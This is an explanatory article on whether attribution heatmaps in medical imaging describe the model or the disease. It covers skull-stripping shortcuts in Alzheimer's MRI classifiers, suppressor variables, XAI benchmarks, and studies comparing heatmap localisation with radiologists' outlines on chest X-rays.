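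The fourth step deals with the problem of averages. Suppose patients' region scores have an average correlation of 0.50 with their own tau scans and 0.49 with the scans of other patients at the same stage of disease. Nearly all of the apparently good agreement would then come from the pattern the patients share. If the correlation with other patients' scans were 0.20 instead, the scores would contain information about where each individual patient's disease is.

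## Can an attribution be faithful to the model and still mislead about the disease?

A faithful attribution can still mislead about the disease, because it describes what the model uses, and a model can predict well from things that aren't signs of the disease. The model may use a shortcut, such as a trace of the preparation software that happens to predict the diagnosis in the training data. It may also use a suppressor variable, such as a healthy region that makes a diseased one more useful for prediction. In both cases a region's high score can accurately describe the model, but a neurologist who reads it as a sign of disease will be wrong.

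### Models that use the brain's outline

Researchers usually remove the skull from a brain scan before training a model on it. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether this step changes what a network learns. They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from ADNI, matched the groups by age and sex, and warped every scan to fit a standard brain. They then made eight versions of each scan, four of the whole head and four of only the brain. In each set of four, one version kept its normal greys and the other three were black and white, with every voxel above a brightness threshold turned white.

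They trained the same small convolutional network up to 30 times on each version, using ten ways of splitting the data and three sets of starting weights. The average accuracies were:

| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

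Removing the skull raised accuracy by ten points, and then converting the images to black and white did not lower it at the highest threshold. The network can therefore classify the images from shapes alone. At the lowest threshold, nearly all brain tissue turns white, leaving little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet accuracy was still 78.1%.

The researchers' LRP heatmaps support the same conclusion, with relevance mostly along the edge of the tissue. The silhouette network's heatmaps correlated at 0.58 with those of the network trained on normal skull-free scans, higher than for any other version. For the network trained on normal whole-head scans, the correlation was 0.13. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on contours that skull removal introduces, and they call this a shortcut.

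### Is the outline an artefact or a sign of atrophy?

But a brain's outline also carries real information about the disease. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and the grooves on its surface widen, so software that traces the surface will pick up some of the atrophy, and warping removes only part of this effect. The researchers say that skull removal steers the network towards volume, which is a well-established marker of the disease rather than an artefact.

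Their own table supports part of this objection. At the highest threshold, which preserves the shapes of the ventricles and the hippocampus, a network reached 78.0% on whole-head scans, where no software had traced the brain. So the 81.6% on skull-free scans at the same threshold doesn't show that the network relied on the outline. The silhouette result is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that the outline predicts the diagnosis, not why.

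The hospital where a scan was taken could be one cause. Unlike in the earlier invented example, the same software processed both groups, but it may trim scans from different scanners differently. Tinauer and colleagues didn't match the groups by site. In the pool they drew from, one site had 83 scans of patients and 24 of healthy people, while another had 11 scans of patients and 122 of healthy people. An outline that revealed the site would therefore help predict the diagnosis.

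The best evidence comes from new scans. The supplement to the paper describes a test on 358 scans of patients and 401 of healthy people from two Austrian studies:

| Training scans | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, normal greys | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed, normal greys | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, lowest threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Whole head, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |

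The ten-point advantage from removing the skull almost disappeared, and the silhouette network did little better than calling everyone healthy, which would be right 53% of the time. The researchers also found that skull removal left systematically different brain volumes in the Austrian and ADNI scans, even though they had prepared both with the same software.

We would expect this result from a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one. A network that measured real atrophy could fail in the same way if the software made every Austrian brain look slightly larger or smaller. The last row of the table also counts against the shortcut theory, because that network's performance collapsed without any skull removal. The evidence is strong that these networks use the outline, but only moderate that the outline is an artefact. A more direct test would remove the skull from the same test scans with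 a different program. Each patient's atrophy would be the same in both versions, so any change in the logit would come from the software.

Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks use brain shape to classify scans from several databases, even when shape should have no clinical relevance. Standard preparation often only shifts, rotates and stretches the whole scan. When they added a flexible warp that aligned the brains' contours, the effect of shape disappeared. Tinauer and colleagues also used a flexible warp, but the outline still mattered, perhaps because a warp that fits the image as a whole doesn't necessarily fit its edge. Aligning the contours would also remove any difference in outline caused by atrophy.

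### Does relevance at the edge prove anything?

A heatmap that highlights the brain's edge is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs:

- **Biased:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of each had the watermark.
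- **Clean:** no photograph had it.

The biased networks learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photographs where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. A method that reveals shortcuts should therefore highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others. None of the five methods did, including the two forms of LRP. They highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained on images without it. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network.

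Some of this highlighting may be faithful. The AUROC of the clean networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had watermarks, so the watermarks did affect these networks. But the heatmaps didn't show whether a watermark had only slightly disturbed a network or was a shortcut the network had learned.

Skull removal leaves a sharp edge between bright tissue and a black background. LRP might well highlight that edge even if the network had learned nothing from it. Siegel and colleagues saw a similar effect at the edges of the ventricles. The accuracies in the Tinauer study are therefore much better evidence than the heatmaps.

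### Shortcuts with no visible edge

Other shortcuts lie within ordinary anatomy. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) showed that networks can identify sex and race from brain scans with the skull removed from the image. On the ADNI dataset, the F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex. For race, they were 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants. The test group included only 17 Black participants.

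They then trained networks to diagnose Alzheimer's disease on deliberately unbalanced data. One sex was overrepresented among the patients and the other among the healthy people, and the test data had the opposite imbalance. These networks performed significantly worse than networks trained on data without this mismatch. The drop was smaller in the equivalent experiment on race, where the researchers had to use a milder imbalance because they had too few scans from Black participants.

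Achara and colleagues had difficulty finding a common pattern in the heatmaps that revealed the shortcut, so they compared region rankings instead. For each experiment, they ranked the atlas regions for three networks: a diagnostic network with the bias, one without it, and a network that identified sex or race. They subtracted the unbiased network's ranking from the other two and correlated the results. A high correlation would mean that the bias had moved the diagnostic network towards the regions that reveal sex or race.

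| Experiment | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first imbalance | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second imbalance | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because subtracting the same ranking from two others makes the results resemble each other. Three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers ran a permutation test to allow for this, and three of the six results passed. The method also needs an unbiased network for comparison, which a hospital that has bought a single model won't have. A doctor with only the biased network's table would see a list of normal brain regions.

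### How an atlas table can hide a shortcut

As in the earlier example of trimmed scans, pooling over an atlas can make a shortcut at the brain's edge look like disease in the cortex. Suppose a network gives a patient a logit of 2.0. Of this, 1.6 comes from the way software trimmed the surface of the brain, and 0.4 from the hippocampi. A faithful voxel map would show a bright ring around the brain and two small spots inside it. In the atlas table, the ring's 1.6 goes to the cortical parcels it crosses:

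| Region | From the trimmed edge | From tissue inside | Score in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal cortex | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Temporal cortex | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hippocampi | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Parietal cortex | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Occipital cortex | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

A neurologist would see only the last column, which shows no sign of the trimmed edge. The scores add up exactly to the logit. They would probably also pass a deletion test, because replacing the frontal cortex with healthy tissue replaces its trimmed edge too.

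Researchers could add the outermost 2 mm of the brain to the atlas as its own region. The table would then show 1.6 for the surface and 0.4 for the hippocampi, so anyone could see that something was odd, and an engineer would know what to check. But the cortex is only about 2 to 4 mm thick, so the new region would contain a lot of real cortex, and a high score could mean thin cortex as easily as careless trimming.

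### A healthy region that the model needs

A region can also score highly when there is no shortcut and the model is working perfectly. Suppose the volume of a person's hippocampus depends on only two things, the disease and the size of their head. A second region, which the disease never affects, depends only on head size. Measured as differences from the healthy average, in arbitrary units:

*H* = *D* + *S*

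*R* = *S*

*H* is the hippocampus, *R* is the reference region, *S* is the effect of head size, and *D* is the effect of the disease, which is −1 in patients and 0 in healthy people. With equal numbers of large and small heads in each group, there are four kinds of people:

| Person | *H* | *R* | *H* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, large head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Healthy, small head | −1 | −1 | 0 |
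| Patient, large head | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Patient, small head | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The hippocampus alone gives an accuracy of 75% at best, because a patient with a large head has a bigger hippocampus than a healthy person with a small one. The reference region alone is useless, since it has the same values in both groups. But subtracting it from the hippocampus cancels head size and leaves only the disease effect, which separates the groups perfectly. A model that does this could have the logit:

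*h* = 4*R* − 4*H* − 2

This gives every patient a logit of 2 (an 88% predicted probability of disease) and every healthy person a logit of −2 (12%). The reference region has as large a weight as the hippocampus. If the reference region's volume varied only half as much with head size, its weight would have to be twice as large.

The patient with the large head has a hippocampus that is exactly average for a healthy person, so it contributes −4 × 0 = 0. Her reference region contributes 4 × 1 = 4, and the constant brings the logit to 2. The table of region scores therefore attributes her diagnosis entirely to the healthy reference region, even though the hippocampus is the diseased one. The table describes the model's arithmetic exactly. A deletion test would confirm it, because setting the reference region to its average value lowers her logit from 2 to −2 and reverses the diagnosis. Doing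 the same for everyone reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

The reference region is a suppressor variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression in causal terms. Disease and head size are unrelated in the population, but both affect the hippocampus, so they become related once we know its volume. If two people have the same hippocampal volume, the one with the larger head is more likely to be ill.

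Brain researchers routinely correct volumes for head size, usually by hand. A network trained on whole scans may learn its own correction, and nobody can predict which structure it will use. It might use the brain's outline, which shows how large the brain is. A pure suppressor, which only helps correct other measurements, can't diagnose anyone by itself. So in ADNI, where a silhouette was enough for 78.1%, the outline must also have carried information about the diagnosis.

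Comparing group averages is a simple way to screen out pure suppressors in additive models. In the example, the reference region contributes an average of 0 in both patients and healthy people, while the hippocampus contributes an average of 4 in patients and 0 in healthy people. Zhang and Tang reported differences in group averages for RegionFM, so pure suppression can't explain why the cerebellum ranked third on one of their datasets. But a doctor reads one patient's table, where a suppressor can still rank first.

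### Which methods credit suppressors?

Nearly all the popular attribution methods give a suppressor variable a nonzero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this algebraically for a problem like the one above. One feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other, the suppressor, contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The methods that give the suppressor a nonzero score include gradients, integrated gradients, permutation importance, both marginal and conditional Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

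The same applies to deletion. In their analysis, removing the suppressor from the best linear model increases the average squared error by:

α²*c*²*s*₁²

Here *c* is the correlation between the two features' noise, *s*₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in the informative feature, and α is a scaling factor. The increase is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or absent. A deletion test therefore can't reveal that a highly scored region is a suppressor, because both the test and the attribution measure how much the model relies on the region.

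The activation pattern, which Wang and colleagues used for their linear model, gives the suppressor zero. It is each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the hippocampus example, the reference region has a covariance of 0 with the logit and the hippocampus has −1, where the minus sign means that a smaller hippocampus goes with a higher logit. But the activation pattern can be unfaithful to the model. If the amygdala shrinks in the same patients, it will also have a high covariance with the logit, even if the model ignores it.

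*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class determined a pattern on the left side of the image, and an unrelated disturbance covered the upper left and upper right corners. Linear classifiers learned to use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separated the class-related pixels from the rest. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, LRP and Shapley values did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no class signal, than to the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

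*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model and images of 64 × 64 pixels, a setting closer to brain scans than linear classifiers on 64 pixels. The models had to recognise shapes made of four blocks, like those in Tetris, against different backgrounds. With a smooth background, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so a model can use pixels next to a shape to cancel the background behind it. Explanations were usually worse with this background than with random noise. In two of the four tasks, an edge-detection filter that did not use the model beat nearly every explanation method. Methods built on activation patterns did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes could move and rotate.

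The benchmark is biased because it treats every pixel of a shape as important, when a model may need only some of them. For this reason, Clark and colleagues chose measures that penalise missing pixels lightly, but they concede that a benchmark like theirs may still reject a method that would be good enough in practice.

### Benchmarks on brain MRI

*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) adds artificial lesions to MRI scans, so researchers know exactly where the evidence is. It uses these instead of expert annotations because experts may overlook a feature that distinguishes the classes, and a heatmap that found it would then look wrong. The study covers only one type of network, and it notes that other definitions of a correct explanation are possible.

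*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used this kind of data to test PatternLocal, a method that extends activation patterns to nonlinear models. When the scoring counted all features, PatternLocal and LIME did worse than the other methods. When it counted only the most confident areas, PatternLocal highlighted fewer areas than LIME and matched the lesions better. A method's rank in one benchmark is also a poor guide to its rank in another. Edge-detection filters did very well in XAI-TRIS but failed completely here because the lesions were diffuse and had no strong borders.

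Neither benchmark imitates atrophy. Unlike a lesion, which is visible where it lies, a shrunken hippocampus can be recognized only by comparing it with something else, and this comparison creates suppressors. A more relevant benchmark would shrink the hippocampus in scans of people with different head sizes, then measure how much attribution each method assigns to the unchanged regions.

### Should an attribution describe the model or the disease?

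Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, who developed these benchmarks, think that methods which mark suppressors as important are unfit for most of their intended uses. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), they propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, here the diagnosis. They argue that people already assume this when they use explanations to check a model, discover something about a disease or choose a treatment. Additive and other "interpretable" models can also mark suppressors as important, as the hippocampus example shows.

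The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model, which is the sense of *faithfulness* used so far. There is a similar debate about Shapley values, between marginal values, which describe the model, and conditional values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) holds that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), the same work tested both on a model of loan defaults by checking how far applicants could lower their predicted risk by changing the features each method picked out. Marginal values did better, and the researchers recommended them for most purposes. The 2021 paper objects that this ignores the people to whom the model will be applied. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.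 But switching to conditional values wouldn't satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because conditional values also credit suppressors.

The strongest reason for attributions to describe the model is that suppressors can cause errors. Suppose the patient with the large head once had a stroke that shrank her reference region, so that *R* is 0 instead of +1. Her logit falls from 2 to −2, and the model misses her disease. A neurologist could anticipate this only if the table showed that the model depends on the reference region. An attribution that met the association requirement would give the region a score of zero and hide the cause of the mistake.

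The requirement can also exclude real signs of disease. Suppose a disease shrinks either the left or the right hippocampus and enlarges the other, while healthy people have two small ones or two large ones. Each side alone has the same range of volumes in both groups, so neither is associated with the diagnosis, but the two together determine it. *cc-Shapley* points out that combinations of variables can contain information that no single variable does. XAI-TRIS includes a task of this kind, in which the class depends on whether two shapes have the same brightness or one is bright and the other dark. No single pixel is associated with the class, yet the benchmark rightly counts the pixels of both shapes as important.

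Finally, shortcuts also satisfy the requirement, since a badly trimmed edge that is more common in patients is statistically associated with the diagnosis. A method that met the requirement perfectly would therefore leave out the suppressor, which often makes a model more accurate, and keep the shortcut, which may fail at another hospital.

Still, Haufe and colleagues are right about how people read these scores. A neurologist who sees +4 beside a healthy region will probably conclude, wrongly, that the region is diseased or that the model is broken. Haufe and colleagues also accept that different users need different explanations. A developer may want to know every feature the model uses, while a doctor wants to know whether those features are biologically relevant.

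This suggests reporting separately whether changing each region changes the logit and whether that region differs between patients and healthy people, instead of arguing over one score.

| | Differs between patients and healthy people | Doesn't differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing it changes the logit** | Sign of disease, or a shortcut | Suppressor, or part of a combination |
| **Changing it doesn't change the logit** | Sign of disease or shortcut that the model ignores | Irrelevant |

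Researchers can establish the second fact without the model by comparing the region's volume or brightness in the two groups. But they can't tell from these two facts whether the region is a sign of disease or a shortcut. The outline of the brain in Tinauer and colleagues' scans belongs in the top left cell in either case, and only scans from another country gave anyone a reason to doubt that it was a sign of disease.

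## How well do heatmaps find abnormalities that radiologists have outlined?

Heatmaps find outlined abnormalities much less reliably than radiologists do. On the chest X-rays that researchers use most for this test, the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline in about 40% to 60% of cases, compared with 80% to 90% for a second group of radiologists.

Researchers can't run this test for Alzheimer's disease, because nobody can outline atrophy the way a radiologist outlines a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax has a specific location in each patient, so researchers can compare the radiologist's outline with that patient's heatmap. Atrophy is a loss of tissue spread over many regions. A neurologist could outline a patient's hippocampus, but the outline wouldn't show whether the disease had shrunk it or it had always been small.

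### Hit rate, overlap and the two causes of a miss

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scored pixel lies inside the outline. Overlap is stricter, because it also depends on the size and shape of the highlighted area. Researchers choose a cut-off, keep the pixels above it and calculate the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the heatmap and the outline) / (pixels in either)

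If the outline covers 100 pixels, the heatmap has 80 pixels above the cut-off, and 45 pixels are in both, the IoU is 45/135 = 0.33. The Dice coefficient for the same two shapes is 0.5, so IoU and Dice scores aren't directly comparable.

A heatmap may miss an outlined abnormality because it is unfaithful to the model, or because the model used something outside the outline. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that detects fractures only from a marker in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and score zero, while one that highlighted bones at random would sometimes hit the fracture.

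Hit rate and overlap therefore measure plausibility. They are still much stricter tests than a comparison with published papers, because each patient's heatmap has to match that patient's abnormality.

### Eight methods and four criteria

The best-known early study is Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to recognise pneumothorax on 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia on 14,863, and tested eight heatmap methods against four criteria:

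- **Localisation:** does the heatmap match the radiologists' outlines or boxes?
- **Sensitivity to trained weights:** does the heatmap change when random numbers replace the weights?
- **Repeatability:** do two training runs of the same network give similar heatmaps?
- **Reproducibility:** do two different types of network give similar heatmaps?

They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the heatmap highlights. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1.

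They also scored two alternatives to a heatmap. One was a network they trained directly on the outlines or boxes. The other was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient and involves no model.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
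| Average outline, same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average outline shows where an abnormality usually appears. XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over segments of the image, was the only method that significantly beat this baseline on either task. For pneumonia, every other method did worse than the baseline.

But XRAI failed the second criterion on both tasks. After Arun and colleagues randomised all the network's weights, XRAI's heatmaps resembled the originals more than heatmaps for two different patients typically resemble each other. So XRAI, which agreed best with radiologists, was one of the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. For two other methods, heatmaps from a random network located pneumonia better than those from the trained one.

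Only Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed the weight test on both tasks. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that guided backpropagation ignores a network's higher layers, because Arun and colleagues scored the test after randomising every layer.

Heatmaps also varied between networks. For pneumothorax, the heatmaps from two training runs of a classifier had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Two networks trained on the outlines scored 0.98, but the comparison is a little unfair because networks trained on the same outlines should agree, whereas two classifiers may use different evidence.

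None of the eight methods passed all four criteria. SmoothGrad failed all four on pneumothorax, although it was the most reliable method in Siegel and colleagues' brain experiments. A method's success on one kind of image is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Where the gap with radiologists is widest

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on test X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same abnormalities and marked the most representative point of each. The second group's score against the first shows how well a heatmap could reasonably be expected to do.

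Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network was generally the best, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The comparison included only abnormalities that the model had detected, so missed diagnoses don't explain these gaps.

The gap was widest for lung lesions such as nodules, where overlap was 76% lower and the hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. A coarse grid would cause all three problems. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the same type of network, with a final grid of 10 × 10 cells, each of which can easily be larger than a nodule.

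High accuracy didn't guarantee a good heatmap. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. However, the heatmaps overlapped with the first group's outlines better than the second group's outlines did for two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and filled air spaces (consolidation).

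Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less often than radiologists do. On 520 findings from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

### How much would a misplaced box score?

Chest abnormalities tend to occur in the same few places, so a heatmap can score well without locating anything in the patient. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) measured this by drawing a box around the highlighted area, scoring it, and scoring it again after shifting it, placing it at random or centring it in the image. For each finding, Qiu used whichever of these three placements scored best.

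On 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, Grad-CAM's box reached an IoU of at least 0.1 in 53% of cases, averaged over eight findings. The moved box, which was the right size but in the wrong place, did so in 36%, or about two-thirds as often. A fixed box could satisfy a slightly looser measure every time for an enlarged heart, so Qiu left that finding out when counting successes. Grad-CAM and a closely related method significantly beat the moved box on only two to four of the other seven findings.

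Radiologists can pass this test. On the X-rays that Saporta and colleagues collected, radiologists scored higher than their own moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, while the heatmaps scored higher than theirs on two or three. The radiologists' count depended on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group's outlines were used as the correct answer.

Overlap also depends heavily on the cut-off, so a researcher could make the same heatmaps look better or worse without changing the model or the method. With the usual cut-off, the boxes from the related method had a median area 5.9 times that of the radiologist's box. A box that large can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or about 0.17, even if it contains the radiologist's whole box. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% of the heatmap's range increased the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 53% to 59%, but cut the share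 reaching 0.5 from 14% to 7%.

Qiu's own method shows that better localisation can come with lower faithfulness. It multiplies the classifier's heatmap by a second map, which scores how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 others. The second map comes from a different network, trained without diagnoses. The product beat its moved boxes on five or six of the seven findings. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured the change in the classifier's output. This is to be expected, because the second map describes a network that didn't make the prediction.

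### A model whose misses are its own

MedicalPatchNet makes it easier to tell whether a heatmap misses an abnormality because the heatmap is unfaithful or because the model relied on other parts of the image. It cuts an X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 square patches, and a standard network classifies each patch separately. The logit for the whole image is the average of the 64 patch logits. For example, four patches with logits of 4, 1, −1 and 0 would give an image logit of 1, which is a probability of 73%.

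Wienholt and colleagues trained their patch-based network on 223,414 X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.907 on the ten findings that radiologists had outlined, compared with 0.908 for the same network applied to whole images. On all 14 findings in the dataset, the AUROCs were 0.902 and 0.911. These losses are far smaller than RegionFM's on brain scans. Many chest abnormalities are visible within one patch, and Wienholt and colleagues trained their network for the task, whereas Zhang and Tang kept their encoder frozen. Pneumonia was the main exception, and larger patches improved the results for it.

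These are the hit rates for the unscaled patch logits, for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and for radiologists:

| Finding | MedicalPatchNet | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Atelectasis | 39% | 41% | 87% |
| Enlarged heart | 27% | 38% | 97% |
| Consolidation | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 60% | 65% | 77% |
| Widened heart and central chest | 32% | 39% | 96% |
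| Lung lesion | 56% | 22% | 85% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 37% | 31% | 72% |
| Pneumothorax | 79% | 20% | 100% |
| Support devices | 67% | 27% | 93% |
| **Average** | **49%** | **38%** | **81%** |

MedicalPatchNet has a better average than Grad-CAM but beats it on only four of the ten findings. Two of those, pneumothorax and lung lesions, have very few cases, and the confidence interval for lung lesions runs from 27% to 82%. Wienholt and colleagues report that MedicalPatchNet does better on nine findings, but they count the better of two versions of its map. The other version multiplies every patch logit by the image's predicted probability. This can't change which patch is highest in a single map, so the versions presumably differ because the researchers average maps from many shifted copies of the X-ray, each with its own probability. Surprisingly, this minor choice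 changes the hit rate for support devices from 67% to 41%.

Which method overlaps better with the radiologists' outlines depends on which cases are included. Among abnormalities that both the heatmap and the radiologists marked, MedicalPatchNet's best IoU was 0.168 and Grad-CAM's was 0.227. When Wienholt and colleagues included false alarms and missed abnormalities, which have an overlap of zero, MedicalPatchNet scored higher, with 0.069 against 0.052. This seems to be because it makes fewer such errors, not because it traces abnormalities more accurately.

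The 49% is the most informative figure. MedicalPatchNet's patch logits are exactly what the model averages, so unfaithful explanations can't account for many of its misses. Some are near misses, because a patch is an eighth of the image wide and its brightest point can fall just outside an outline. Others come from patients whose abnormality the model failed to detect. In many of the rest, the model's strongest evidence was probably somewhere the radiologists hadn't marked.

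In one published example, the model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and its map and three post-hoc heatmaps all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues had warned about this case. Most of a chest tube may lie outside the outlined area, so a heatmap that highlights the tube counts as a miss even though it shows what went wrong.

### Does a heatmap in the right place mean a correct diagnosis?

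Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the position of a heatmap can warn of an error. They scored each heatmap by dividing the share of the attribution that falls in the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest covers half the image and gets 80% of the attribution, the score is 1.6. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam.

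Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect. For DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for correct and false reports alike. This table shows how well two measures separated them, where 0.5 is guessing:

| DenseNet-121 | Training hospital | Second US hospital | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
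| Chest region score | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Combining the region score with confidence barely improved error detection, and in Vietnam it made detection worse. The combined formula treated a heatmap concentrated on the chest as a sign of error, because predictions with such heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital, but in Vietnam they were less often wrong.

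The result was weak because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its heatmap lies in the chest too. The study used one large region, and scoring each lobe of the lung separately might work better. But the same problem would arise in the brain if a healthy person's naturally small hippocampus caused a false diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The hippocampus would rightly get a high score, so the score would not help detect the error.

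### Lesions in three-dimensional scans

X-rays are flat, whereas a heatmap for an MRI or CT scan also has to find the right slice. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared a 3D convolutional network (ResNet) explained by Grad-CAM with a transformer explained by its own attention. The transformer's first part turns each slice into a token, and its second part combines the slices. One radiologist with five years of experience judged 50 heatmaps per model from each of three datasets, without being told which model had produced them:

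| | ResNet, right slice | ResNet, lesion's core | Transformer, right slice | Transformer, lesion's core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Lung CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| **Total out of 150** | **37** | **0** | **136** | **57** |

The ResNet classified reasonably well on the first two datasets, with an AUC of 0.91 for breast cancer and 0.92 for lung nodule malignancy. It must have extracted useful information from the scans, yet none of its 100 heatmaps pointed to the core of a lesion. Grad-CAM's coarseness is a likely reason. On the knee scans the AUC was only 0.69, so the model itself may have been the problem there.

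The transformer did far better, but its heatmaps still missed the core in 93 of 150 cases. For torn knee cartilage, it nearly always found the slice containing the tear but almost never located the tear itself. The comparison changes both the model and the explanation method, so it can't show which caused the improvement. It also relies on one reader's judgement, and that reader may have been able to tell the two kinds of heatmap apart because they look quite different.

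### Scores for the layers of the retina

Eye researchers have applied the atlas approach to a different organ. Optical coherence tomography produces a cross-section of the retina in which its layers appear as thin bands. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, first trained a network to outline these layers, then trained it to diagnose four diseases using a mixture of what it had learned about anatomy and about disease. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps, added up the values in each layer and divided by the total. These layers most often made up the top three:

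| Disease | Top three layers | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic macular oedema | Outer nuclear, photoreceptor segment junction, outer plexiform | 58% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | Two outer segment layers, pigment epithelium | 63% |
| Glaucoma | Inner nuclear, outer plexiform, outer nuclear | 59% |
| Epiretinal membrane | Ganglion cell, inner plexiform, nerve fibre | 61% |

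Three of the lists fit what eye doctors would expect. For example, epiretinal membrane is scar tissue on the inner surface of the retina, and all three layers listed for it are on that side. The exception is glaucoma, whose list omits the nerve fibre layer, where doctors traditionally look for the disease. Chang and colleagues cite studies that found changes in the other layers, but this support is loose, like the support Zhang and Tang found for RegionFM. Because the scores are sums, thicker layers also tend to score higher.

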